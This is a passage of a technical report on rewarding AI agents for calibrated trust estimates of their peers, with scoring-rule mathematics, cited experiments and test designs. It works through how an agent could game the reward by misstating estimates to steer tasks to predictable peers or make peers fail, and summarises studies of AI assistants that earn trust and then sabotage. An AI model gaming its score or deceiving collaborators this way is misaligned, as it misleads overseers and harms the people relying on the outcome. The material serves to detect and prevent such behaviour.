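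On the five mathematics sets, this method had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that the separation helps. However, Ma and colleagues' confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the answer's correctness with the whole group's success rate, rather than a Brier score. If a peer answers only once, there is no group success rate and this reward would reduce to absolute error, so the designer should use the Brier score instead.

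With the rewards separated this way, only the task reward applies to the agent's choice of peer and its instructions. However, an estimate written before the agent acts can still steer its later actions, so the agent should write it after acting or once its peers have finished. The agent also gets no reward for reading a peer's record carefully. A compromise is to apply the score to everything the agent writes while it studies its peers, as Epistemic Context Learning does with its naming reward, but not to its choices or instructions.

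A separate prediction loss has a similar effect because its gradient leaves out the agent's influence on the peer. The table compares these options, assuming the estimates are honest.

| Method | Can reward choosing a predictable failure | Can reward making an unused peer fail | Trains written reasoning about peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only the peer used, with a low enough k | No | No | Yes |
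| Fixed list of scored peers | No | Yes, if the agent can influence them | Yes |
| Fixed list with a bonus for success | No | No | Yes |
| Score applied only to an estimate stated after acting | No | No | No |
| Separate prediction loss | No | No | No |

If the peers always answer first, a fixed list is the simplest choice. The weight then doesn't affect which actions bring the most reward, so the designer can set it according to how quickly the agent learns each skill. If the agent also instructs its peers, the bonus or the separation of rewards is safer. None of these methods is enough when someone else acts on the estimate. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an agent rewarded for accuracy may then steer that person towards more predictable decisions.

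## When a stated estimate decides who is used or changes how peers behave

An agent can sometimes raise its score by stating a trust estimate it doesn't believe, whereas it could make the distorted choices in the previous section with honest estimates. This can happen if the estimate decides which peer gets a task, or if a peer works differently when the agent states more trust in it. In both cases, the estimate affects the outcome that the designer scores it against, which breaks one of the assumptions that make honesty the best strategy.

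Most of the evidence on this problem is mathematical, and the training experiments use small simulated forecasters rather than language models.

### When the estimate selects the peer

Suppose peer A has a 0.5 probability of succeeding at a task and peer B has a 0.25 probability. A program asks the agent to estimate both probabilities, then gives the task to the peer with the higher estimate. The designer can score only the estimate for that peer, because the other peer never attempts the task. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Hudson works through with the log score.

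If the agent honestly states 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the program picks A, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the agent instead states 0.2 for A, the program picks B, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The lie raises the agent's score and halves the chance of success. Nobody discovers it, because A never attempts the task and the only estimate checked against an outcome, the one for B, is perfectly calibrated. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, calculate that the same lie also raises the expected reward under the Brier score, from −0.25 to −0.19.

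The lie works because B's results are easier to predict than A's. An agent that honestly reports a peer's reliability r has an expected Brier loss of r(1 − r). The worse of two peers is therefore more predictable only when their reliabilities add up to less than 1. If both peers succeed more than half the time, the agent has no reason to steer the task to the worse one.

An agent rewarded for improving on an earlier forecast can have a different reason to lie, which is to steer the decision towards an option that earlier forecasters misjudged. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees with the wind forecast but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.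 If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the program always picks the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or log score, treats success and failure alike. A task reward is not symmetric, so adding one can help. Suppose the agent's reward is 1 if the chosen peer succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus k times the Brier loss in either case. If k is at most 1, the agent maximizes its expected reward by getting the most reliable peer chosen and reporting that peer's reliability honestly, for the same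 reason as in the previous section.

Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result for any proper score that stays between 0 and 1. The weight on the score must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected task reward between any two options. For example, if the peers' reliabilities always differ by more than 0.1, a weight of 0.1 is small enough. However, the agent can still give any sufficiently low estimate for the peers it doesn't want chosen. These estimates may therefore be useless when the preferred peer is unavailable.

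### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

To get honest estimates for every peer, the designer can have the program sometimes give the task to a peer that doesn't have the highest estimate, and divide the chosen peer's score by the probability of choosing it. This is called inverse-probability weighting. If the program had a 10% chance of choosing B, it multiplies B's score by ten, so B's expected contribution is 0.1 × 10 = 1 times its ordinary expected score. The agent's expected total is then the same as if both peers had attempted the task, so the agent gains nothing by changing which peer the program favours.

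The table gives the expected log score in the earlier example, with an honest estimate for B throughout.

| How the program chooses and scores | Agent states 0.5 for A | Agent states 0.2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher estimate | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Picks the higher estimate 90% of the time | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| Same, with inverse-probability weighting | −1.26 | −1.48 |

Random choice alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie. It does so only together with the weighting.

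Chen and colleagues compare the designer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing its mark by that chance. Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can be the best strategy for every option, whatever the program finally chooses, only if every option has some chance of being chosen, so an agent has no reason to be accurate about a peer that will never be tested.

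The program must therefore sometimes use a peer it expects to fail. In the example, choosing B 10% of the time lowers the success rate from 50% to 47.5%. The designer can lower this chance, but the weights then grow and the reward becomes noisier. With the Brier score and an honest estimate, the standard deviation of B's contribution is 0.22 if the program always scores B, 0.89 if it chooses B 10% of the time, and 2.86 if it chooses B 1% of the time. The designer would need about 17 times as many tasks at 10%, and more than 170 times as many at 1%, to measure B's average score as precisely as when the program always scores B.

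A failed task is usually less serious during training than after deployment, so a designer may accept these failures. If every peer can attempt every training task, scoring all the estimates on a fixed list, as described earlier, is simpler. Weighting is useful when only one peer can do the task, for instance because the task changes a shared database.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning for Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simulated forecasters with this kind of reward. A program had to choose one of two urns, and the goal was to get one of the "red" type. Each forecaster saw the previous forecast and the colour of a ball drawn from one urn, then revised the probability that each urn was red. The program chose the more promising urn 90% of the time. Each forecaster's reward was the amount its revision improved the log score, divided by the probability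 of the program's choice.

Policy gradient training brought the forecasts close to the correct probabilities. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 forecasters that each saw one ball, the final forecast was about as accurate as one from a single forecaster that saw every ball. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce accurate estimates about options when they influence the choice. But each forecaster was a simple formula with 12 adjustable weights, and the urns, unlike peers, did not respond to the forecasts.

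### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids random choices by using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. Under the Brier score with two forecasters, who state q₁ and q₂ for the chosen peer, the first one's expected reward is

(q₂ − r)² − (q₁ − r)²

The term r(1 − r), which made predictable peers attractive, appears in both forecasters' losses, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If both forecasters are honest, each has an expected reward of zero whichever peer the program chooses.

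The program also needs a rule for combining conflicting estimates. In Hudson's main version, it takes the highest estimate given for each peer and chooses the peer for whom that number is largest. Hudson proves that if every forecaster knows the true reliabilities, then in every equilibrium the program chooses the best peer and all forecasters state that peer's reliability honestly. The proof starts from the fact that each forecaster's expected reward in equilibrium is zero, then rules out two kinds of lie.

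1. **Overstating a peer.** Suppose someone states an estimate higher than the best peer's reliability, so the program chooses an overrated peer. Another forecaster can state that peer's true reliability without changing the choice, because the highest estimate still decides. The honest forecaster then expects more than zero, so this was not an equilibrium.
2. **Understating the best peer.** If someone understates the best peer, another forecaster can state its true reliability. The program then chooses that peer and the honest forecaster again expects more than zero.

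Forecasters can still be wrong, within limits, about a peer that the program doesn't choose. In the example, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.25, suppose both forecasters state 0.01 for B. Either could then state 0.51 for B, get B chosen, and beat the other's much worse estimate. Under the log score, this works whenever the other forecaster's estimate for B is below about 0.08. False estimates for B between about 0.08 and 0.5 can therefore persist.

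Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so a designer is unlikely to arrive at one by accident. Choosing peers at random can extend the guarantee to more of them, and with two forecasters the random choices only need to cover peers the designer would be willing to use.

The assumption that every forecaster knows the truth is a serious limitation for trust estimates, because agents often have different evidence about their peers. Suppose A's reliability is 0.5 and B's is 0.45. One forecaster knows both figures, while the other is right about A but puts B at 0.2. If the informed forecaster is honest, the program chooses A and both forecasters expect a reward of zero. If it instead states 0.51 for B, the program chooses B, and the informed forecaster's expected reward under the Brier score is 0.25² − 0.06² = 0.059. It therefore gains by steering the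 task to a peer that its rival misjudges, much as the energy expert did.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A network predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with good predicted outcomes. Hudson let the gradient pass through the effect of the predictions on the decision-maker's choice, so that the network could learn to manipulate that choice.

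With ordinary scoring, the network became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

Hudson then tried to remove manipulation that a network had already learned. Scoring the network against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the choice, because the two methods produce almost the same updates. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same network worked faster and gave better results. The differences didn't bring back the manipulation. That is mildly reassuring for cases where agents have unequal information, but two versions of one network differ much less than two agents with separate records of their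 peers.

### When trust changes the peer

A trust estimate can also change the reliability it describes. Suppose a program gives A more computing time when the agent's estimate q of A's reliability is higher. A's reliability is then a function of the estimate, f(q). An estimate is self-consistent if f(q) = q, meaning it is correct once the agent states it.

The expected Brier loss for stating q is

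f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = q² − 2q·f(q) + f(q)

If f has constant slope a, the slope of this loss is 2(q − f(q)) − a(2q − 1). Setting it to zero gives

q − f(q) = a(q − 1/2)

This estimate maximizes the agent's score if a is below 1/2 and the solution lies between 0 and 1. It is self-consistent only when a is 0 or q is 1/2.

For example, let f(q) = 0.7 + 0.3(q − 0.7), so the self-consistent estimate is 0.7 and the slope is 0.3. The equation becomes 0.7(q − 0.7) = 0.3(q − 0.5), which gives q = 0.85. A's reliability is then 0.745, so the estimate is 0.105 too high. The agent's expected loss is still lower, at 0.201 compared with 0.210 for stating 0.7, because the exaggeration makes A more predictable.

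| Slope of f | Estimate with the best score | A's resulting reliability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.663 | 0.711 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 |

A negative slope could arise if A becomes careless when the agent trusts it. The agent then understates A's reliability, which keeps A careful and slightly more predictable. With a positive slope, the agent exaggerates the differences between good and bad peers. For example, if another peer has a self-consistent estimate of 0.3 and a slope of 0.3, the agent states 0.15 and that peer's reliability falls to 0.255.

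In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) derives a formula that gives the same 0.85. Chan also considers audits as a partial remedy. If an audit adds an expected penalty equal to the squared distance between the agent's estimate and 0.7, the estimate that scores best falls from 0.85 to about 0.74. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.7 without reaching it. The auditor must also know something about the right answer, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

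### How large the error can be

Changing to another strictly proper rule doesn't generally help. Using the convex function G from the section on scoring rules, the agent's expected score is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). Setting its slope to zero gives

q − f(q) = a·G′(q)/G″(q)

where G″ is the curvature of G. The best estimate is self-consistent only if a or G′(q) happens to be zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is not a rare problem. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best estimate is self-consistent, leaving aside estimates of exactly 0 or 1.

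They also give upper limits on the error. For a single yes-or-no estimate under the Brier score, the distance between the estimate and the peer's resulting reliability is at most the largest slope of f times the distance between the estimate and one half, so it can't exceed half the largest slope. A designer who knows that trust has little effect on a peer can therefore conclude that the error is small. If the largest slope is 0.02, for example, the error is at most 0.01.

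For yes-or-no outcomes, the designer can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a rule whose slope is small compared with its curvature. If G(q) = e^(Kq), the error is a/K. With K = 30 and the same f as before, the agent states 0.714 and A's reliability is 0.704.

But this rule penalizes a small error near 0.8 about 8,000 times as heavily as an equally small error near 0.5, so training would teach the agent very little about peers of middling reliability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that permits so little error has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

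With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit applies when an agent predicts which of three peers will solve a problem, or whether a peer will be right, be wrong or refuse. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average straight-line distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulated forecasts influenced the outcome probabilities through randomly generated linear functions, so the results show that substantial errors are possible, but not how common they would be among real peers.

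### Making self-consistent estimates the best ones

Sometimes no estimate is self-consistent. Suppose a program checks A's work whenever the agent's estimate of A's reliability is below 0.8. A succeeds 90% of the time when it expects a check, because it is careful, and only 60% of the time otherwise. Any estimate below 0.8 leads to a reliability of 0.9, and any other estimate leads to 0.6, so every estimate is wrong.

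Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts for such cases. The agent states one estimate of A's reliability for when the program checks its work and another for when it doesn't. If the estimates affect A only through the decision to check, the correct estimates are 0.9 and 0.6, whatever the agent states. If A also sees the estimate and changes its effort, the forecasts must be conditional on that too, so the designer has to identify every route by which an estimate can affect A.

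Conditional forecasts make honest answers possible, but a proper score may still not reward them. The agent can misstate one estimate to bring about whichever condition is easier to predict, just as it could misstate A's reliability to get B chosen. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper rules fail in general here, and suggest scoring an estimate of the squared error (q − r)² instead of the full Brier loss. This removes the r(1 − r) term, which rewards predictability.

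The designer can't observe r, but two attempts by the peer are enough. If y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes of two independent tasks of the same kind, their formula reduces to

penalty = (q − y₁)(q − y₂)

The expected value of each bracket is q − r, so the expected penalty is (q − r)². For an honest estimate of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if both attempts succeed, 0.49 if both fail and −0.21 if they differ. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero. The penalty's standard deviation is 0.21, only slightly more than the 0.18 for an ordinary Brier score on one attempt.

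This method looks particularly suitable for AI peers because a designer can usually run them twice under the same conditions. If the estimate affects A, A must have received the same estimate before each attempt. The expected penalty is then (q − f(q))², which is lowest at the self-consistent estimate of 0.7. An honest agent expects a penalty of zero for every peer, so it gains nothing by steering the choice toward a predictable one. The method doesn't test estimates for peers the program never uses, and no training experiment appears to have applied it to trust in peers.

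Another approach is to treat the outcome's probability as fixed while improving the estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeatedly fitting a forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced leads to a self-consistent forecast. Starting from 0.85 in the example, the estimate moves to 0.745, then 0.714, then 0.704, and approaches 0.7. An auxiliary loss works similarly because it leaves out the estimate's effect on the peer.

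A designer who uses GRPO could get a similar effect by showing the peer the estimate from one sampled response and scoring only the other responses. None of the scored estimates would have affected the outcome, so exaggerating them would bring no benefit. The same method would work when estimates determine which peer is used. This follows from the theory, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Whether a trained agent would learn to do this

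If the reward is the score itself, a policy gradient reinforces any estimate that tends to precede a high score, including one that scores well by influencing the outcome. But it can only reinforce estimates that the agent samples during training. When A's reliability is 0.5 and B's is 0.25, stating 0.4 for A only lowers the score, because the program still picks A. Understating A's reliability raises the score only if the estimate falls below 0.25, so that the program picks B, and an agent whose sampled estimates stay close to 0.5 may never discover this.

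Wang and Pfeiffer found something similar when their program always chose the more promising urn. Most forecasters trained alone still learned to be accurate, although lying would have earned them more. Some learned to understate one urn's chances after drawing a red ball from the other. This got the program to choose the urn they had evidence about, where they could improve the forecast. None learned the matching lie for a blue ball, which requires a much larger understatement. An understatement too small to change the program's choice only lowers the reward.

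Exaggerating a self-affecting estimate is easier to learn in one respect, because even a slight exaggeration raises the expected score. But raising the estimate from 0.7 to 0.85 adds only 0.009 to the expected score per question, while individual scores vary by 0.2 to 0.3, so the agent would need thousands of questions to detect the benefit. A language model might not need that trial and error if it can reason about how the program uses its estimates.

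Blocking the gradient through the estimate's influence removes the direct incentive to influence outcomes, but Hudson lists four other ways a model could come to do so.

- The model may search over possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Selection outside gradient descent may favour models that influence outcomes, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested.
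- A model trained only on past events may generalise badly when it is deployed where its predictions matter.
- Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

Training on past events is already common for forecasting models. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that wrote several forecasts for each of many prediction-market questions whose answers were known. The researchers then trained it to prefer the forecasts closer to the outcomes. The forecasts could not change the outcomes, so the training never rewarded the model for influencing them. A designer could train trust estimates on recorded episodes in the same way. The remaining risk is that the model has learned to seek a high score rather than accuracy. Both goals lead to the same forecasts on past events, so testing on more past events would not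 distinguish them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to make this unlikely. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its deployed predictions may not reward it or affect which version the developers keep. This would rule out, for example, choosing the version whose trust estimates were most accurate after deployment, since that version might have made its peers more predictable. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

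The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own predictions. In the computing-time example, it would predict A's reliability for each estimate the system might announce. Separate code, with rules that people can inspect, would then pick an estimate that equals the reliability predicted if it is announced, which here is 0.7. If several estimates qualified, the code would choose among them, and if none did, it would pick one that came close.

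Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them by accident. They give reasons to expect both but have not demonstrated either in a trained system. They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact, which is the usual situation for agents that judge one another. Their design would rule out rewarding an agent with the score on live episodes that its own estimates influence. A separate predictor trained on recorded episodes would fit the design better.

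### Peers that earn trust in order to exploit it

Some peers may behave well until others trust them and then start to mislead. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning to Lie*, in which 25 teams of three students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the students knowing.

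The researchers tested two versions of the assistant. One significantly lowered the teams' average score, while the other had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Students gave the assistant fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but only after it had done significant harm.

Musaffar and colleagues then gave four language models the same task, using records of the students' games. The models saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the students' discussion. Their scores were similar to the students', and all four scored significantly lower once the assistant turned against the team. The two reasoning models' scores fell the most, partly because they had been higher before the assistant turned. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers did not train them to estimate trust, so the results don't show how an agent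 trained with a proper score would do.

A simple count of successes and failures reacts slowly to such a change. If a peer was right on 8 of 10 questions and is then wrong every time, the estimate from the Beta formula in the first section falls below 0.5 after seven failures. If the peer was right on 80 of 100, it takes 61.

Training with peers that sometimes become unreliable could make an agent react faster when this happens. Suppose all peers have a reliability of 0.75 for ten questions, and then 5% of them fall to 0.2. A perfectly calibrated agent that knows this would state 0.72 for any peer on the eleventh question. It can't protect itself beforehand, because the peers that will become unreliable look like the others. But if a peer fails the next three questions, there is a 63% chance that it has become unreliable, and the best estimate falls to 0.40. For a peer that got 8 of the first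 10 right, the Beta formula would still give 0.60 after those three failures. The agent would learn to react faster only to the kinds of change included in its training, and a peer that adapts to the agent may change in some other way.

A peer might also save its wrong answers for the tasks where they do the most damage. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on ordinary tasks but always wrong on the one task in 50 that matters most. An agent that states 0.95 for every task has an expected Brier loss only 0.018 higher than one that recognises the exceptions, so it has little incentive to look for them. The designer can strengthen that incentive by showing the agent what is at stake in each task and giving more weight to its scores on important ones. If the designer sets the weights before the agent states its estimates, the rule remains strictly proper.

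## Testing calibration and reliance

An agent can score well during training without being able to judge its peers, because it may have memorised the peers it trained with or made them more predictable. A designer therefore needs a separate test with unfamiliar peers whose work the agent cannot influence.

### A basic test

1. Choose peers that the agent did not meet in training and give them random names. Their reliabilities should range from low to high, with many in between, and some peers should be better at one kind of task than another.
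2. Have every peer answer every test question before the agent states anything. The agent's choices then can't determine which outcomes the designer sees.
3. Show the agent each peer's record and collect an estimate for every peer on every question. Withhold the outcomes until the test ends.
4. For each peer and each kind of task, compute the Brier score, the ECE and the AUROC.
5. Compute the same measures for a constant forecast equal to the average success rate, and for the Beta formula applied to each peer's past successes and failures.

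Tests should use new questions as well as new peers, because an agent may cope with one change and not the other. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on marked answers from eight language models. The answers were all to questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The model learned to predict whether an answer was right.

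| Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New peer: Phi-3-mini | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| New peer: Qwen3-32B | 0.029 | 0.877 |
| New questions: TriviaQA | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| New questions, after recalibration | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The model was well calibrated for peers it had never seen, but much less so on a new set of questions. It could still separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions, and recalibrating it with 5% of the new data removed most of the calibration error.

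However, the model could check each answer against its own knowledge. In a version that saw only the question and the option the peer chose, removing the peer's name during training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% and left the ECE at 0.034. Most of the model's skill therefore came from judging answers rather than knowing who gave them. To test whether an agent can judge a peer from its record, the designer should also collect the agent's estimates while hiding the peer's new answers.

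Xiao and colleagues also provide some evidence that results on self-confidence may carry over to peers. When two models in the 70-billion-parameter class were given only the questions, each predicted the other's success about as well as its own. If a model had private information about its own ability, it should have predicted its own success more accurately.

The test needs many questions, because random variation alone produces a positive ECE. If a perfectly calibrated agent spreads its estimates evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.10 with 100 estimates and about 0.03 with 1,000. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulating a calibrated forecaster to see how much error to expect by chance. For trust estimates, the designer can keep the agent's estimates, draw a random outcome for each with the stated probability, compute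 the ECE, and repeat the draw and calculation many times. The real ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all the simulated ones.

### When errors cancel

Suppose an agent judges peers A and B on 100 algebra and 100 geometry questions each. It has learned that geometry is harder, but it can't tell the peers apart.

| Peer and task | Agent's estimate | Success rate | Estimate minus success rate |
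|---|---|---|---|
| A, algebra | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| A, geometry | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| B, algebra | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| B, geometry | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.15 |

If the designer pools the peers' answers, 160 of the 200 that the agent rated 0.80 are right, as are 120 of the 200 it rated 0.60. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the agent trusts A too little and B too much. The pooled AUROC is 0.62, and the Brier score is 0.200, slightly better than the 0.210 the agent would get by always stating the average success rate of 0.70.

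The estimates are useless for choosing between A and B, even though these results look respectable. A and B get the same estimate on every question, so an agent that followed the estimates would choose at random and get a right answer 70% of the time, compared with 85% if it always chose A.

Over a long record, simply counting how often each peer is right would give estimates near 0.85 for A and 0.55 for B. These estimates ignore the topic entirely, yet their Brier score is 0.188.

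The error also shows in the last column of the table, which gives the signed gap for each group. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting this gap for each group because it shows the direction of the error and needs far less data than a binned ECE. Every gap in the table is at least three standard errors from zero.

Separate results for each peer may still hide calibration errors. Suppose A is right on 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions, B has the opposite strengths, and the agent always states 0.70. Its errors then average to zero for each peer and for each topic. The designer will see the errors of 0.20 only by checking each peer on each topic separately.

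Lin and colleagues found errors of this kind in an agent's estimates of its own success. The agent searched for answers to 300 questions and estimated its chance of success at every step. Its estimates were on average 0.17 too low after the first step, but too high late in the task. Pooling all the steps concealed much of this shift. The agent's Brier score was 0.251, worse than the 0.228 of a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

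### Calibration without knowledge

Even good calibration for every peer is weak evidence of judgement, since always stating a peer's average success rate is enough to achieve it.

A forecaster can guarantee calibration on any sequence of outcomes without knowing what produces it, a result Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998. Hart (2022) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts* that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains.

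If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could state the true probability of rain every day and would be calibrated in the long run. It therefore has a good reply to every strategy, including random ones. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single forecasting strategy works against every rainmaker. N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N, so an error of at most 0.1 takes no more than 1,000 days.

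This strategy has to include some randomness. Otherwise, a rainmaker who predicted each forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

An agent that learns the outcome after every estimate could, in principle, pass a calibration test by adjusting its numbers in response to earlier errors, without ever reading a peer's record. Withholding the outcomes during the test prevents this, but the agent might still pass by stating an average success rate it learned in training.

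Measuring calibration with a different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025; revised June 2026) proves that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. The calibration error under any such rule is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration error. The result doesn't cover the log score.

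Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score rather than calibration, because a forecaster can always guarantee calibration. They also describe a procedure, calibeating, that corrects a forecaster's estimates without losing the forecaster's expertise. Each time the forecaster gives an estimate, the procedure replaces it with the success rate on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same estimate. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the outcomes are.

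If correcting an agent's trust estimates gives them a much better score, the agent has the same fault as agent Z in the first section, which discriminated well but was badly calibrated. In the example of A and B, correcting the pooled estimates changes nothing in the long run, because 0.80 and 0.60 are already right on average. Correcting them separately for each peer lowers the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.178, the same score an agent would get if it knew all four success rates.

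However, whether a trained agent beats a comparison forecaster may depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct a case in which one calibrated forecaster does at least as well as another under the Brier score but not under a spherical score. If the agent only narrowly beats the simple count, the designer should check the result under a second rule, preferably one that gives more weight to the decisions that matter.

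Calibration still helps someone who acts on the estimates. Suppose a user always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. Foster and Hart prove that the user's regret equals the calibration error under the scoring rule that matches the user's decision. Regret is how much better the user could have done by choosing the best fixed action for each stated estimate. If the estimates are calibrated, the user gains nothing by treating "0.7" as some other number, though a better-informed agent could still help the user much more.

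### Testing for gaming

The basic test can't detect an agent that improves its score by influencing its peers, because the peers have already finished. To check for such influence, the designer can train two sets of agents that differ only in whether they receive the scoring reward, then have both sets work with the same live peers. The designer then compares how often the peers succeed, which peers the agents choose, and how often the whole task succeeds.

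Suppose the average Brier loss is 0.26 without the scoring reward and 0.17 with it. If the peers succeed half the time in both cases, the agent has probably learned to judge them, since a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. But if their success rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, a constant forecast of 0.2 would have a loss of only 0.16. The agent's forecasts are then worse than a constant forecast, and its loss fell because its peers fail more often.

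The designer can test whether the agent's instructions are responsible for a peer's lower success rate by giving both agents' instructions to fresh copies of the same peer. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 65% requires about 1,400 tasks for each set of instructions, while a fall from 70% to 50% requires only about 90.

A second test changes a peer's reliability midway and, unlike the Flip test, measures how far and how fast the agent's estimate of that reliability moves. It works best when the designer can calculate the correct estimate, as in an example from Chu and Huang.

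In that example, a partner has a 70% chance of being in a good state for jobs of type X, where it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is in a bad state and succeeds 30% of the time. After the first X job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the state, with good and bad equally likely. If the partner succeeded on the first job, its chance of succeeding on the next X job is 0.735. If it failed, the chance is 0.51. The partner's state for jobs of type Y is independent, so a failure on a Y job should not change the estimate for X. An agent can fail this test by adjusting its estimate for X too little after an X job or by changing it after a Y job.

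A third test is to hide the estimate from the peers and from any program that chooses between them. If the peers' success rates change, the estimate was affecting the outcomes it was supposed to predict. The designer can also tell the agent in advance whether its estimate will be hidden. In the previous section's example, a peer got more computing time when the agent trusted it more, and the self-consistent estimate was 0.70 but the best-scoring one was 0.85. If the peer gets the computing time for an estimate of 0.70 whenever the estimate is hidden, an agent that states 0.70 in that case and 0.85 otherwise has probably learned to exaggerate.

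### Testing whether the agent uses its estimates well

An agent may estimate its peers' reliability accurately and still rely on the wrong ones. The clearest demonstration is *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, in which five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the others updated numerical trust scores for one another.

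The agents soon gave the saboteur the lowest scores, but seeing the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. The researchers then replayed the same scores to agents that also had instructions on how to use them. With Grok 4.1 Fast, in a setting with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had computed the scores. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

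The replay is a good test of reliance because the scores stay fixed and only their use changes. When the researchers kept the same instructions but replaced the scores with a constant 0.5, agents reached fewer agreements than with the replayed scores, so the instructions alone did not explain the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores, but the better instructions made no significant difference to its results.

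Chu and Huang test reliance more directly by comparing each decision with the best one available. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to use, check, help or replace an imperfect partner. The model sees the rules, the probabilities and the penalties for each outcome, so the researchers can calculate the expected penalty of every action, including its effect on later decisions. They tested seven models without training them on the task.

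| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless checks, out of 32 | Best first choice when learning mattered, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The needless checks come from 32 scenarios in which the best first decision was to check neither of two partners. The models made 108 such checks, and 61 of them could not have improved any later decision, even if they had been free. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a check that had a fee of 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

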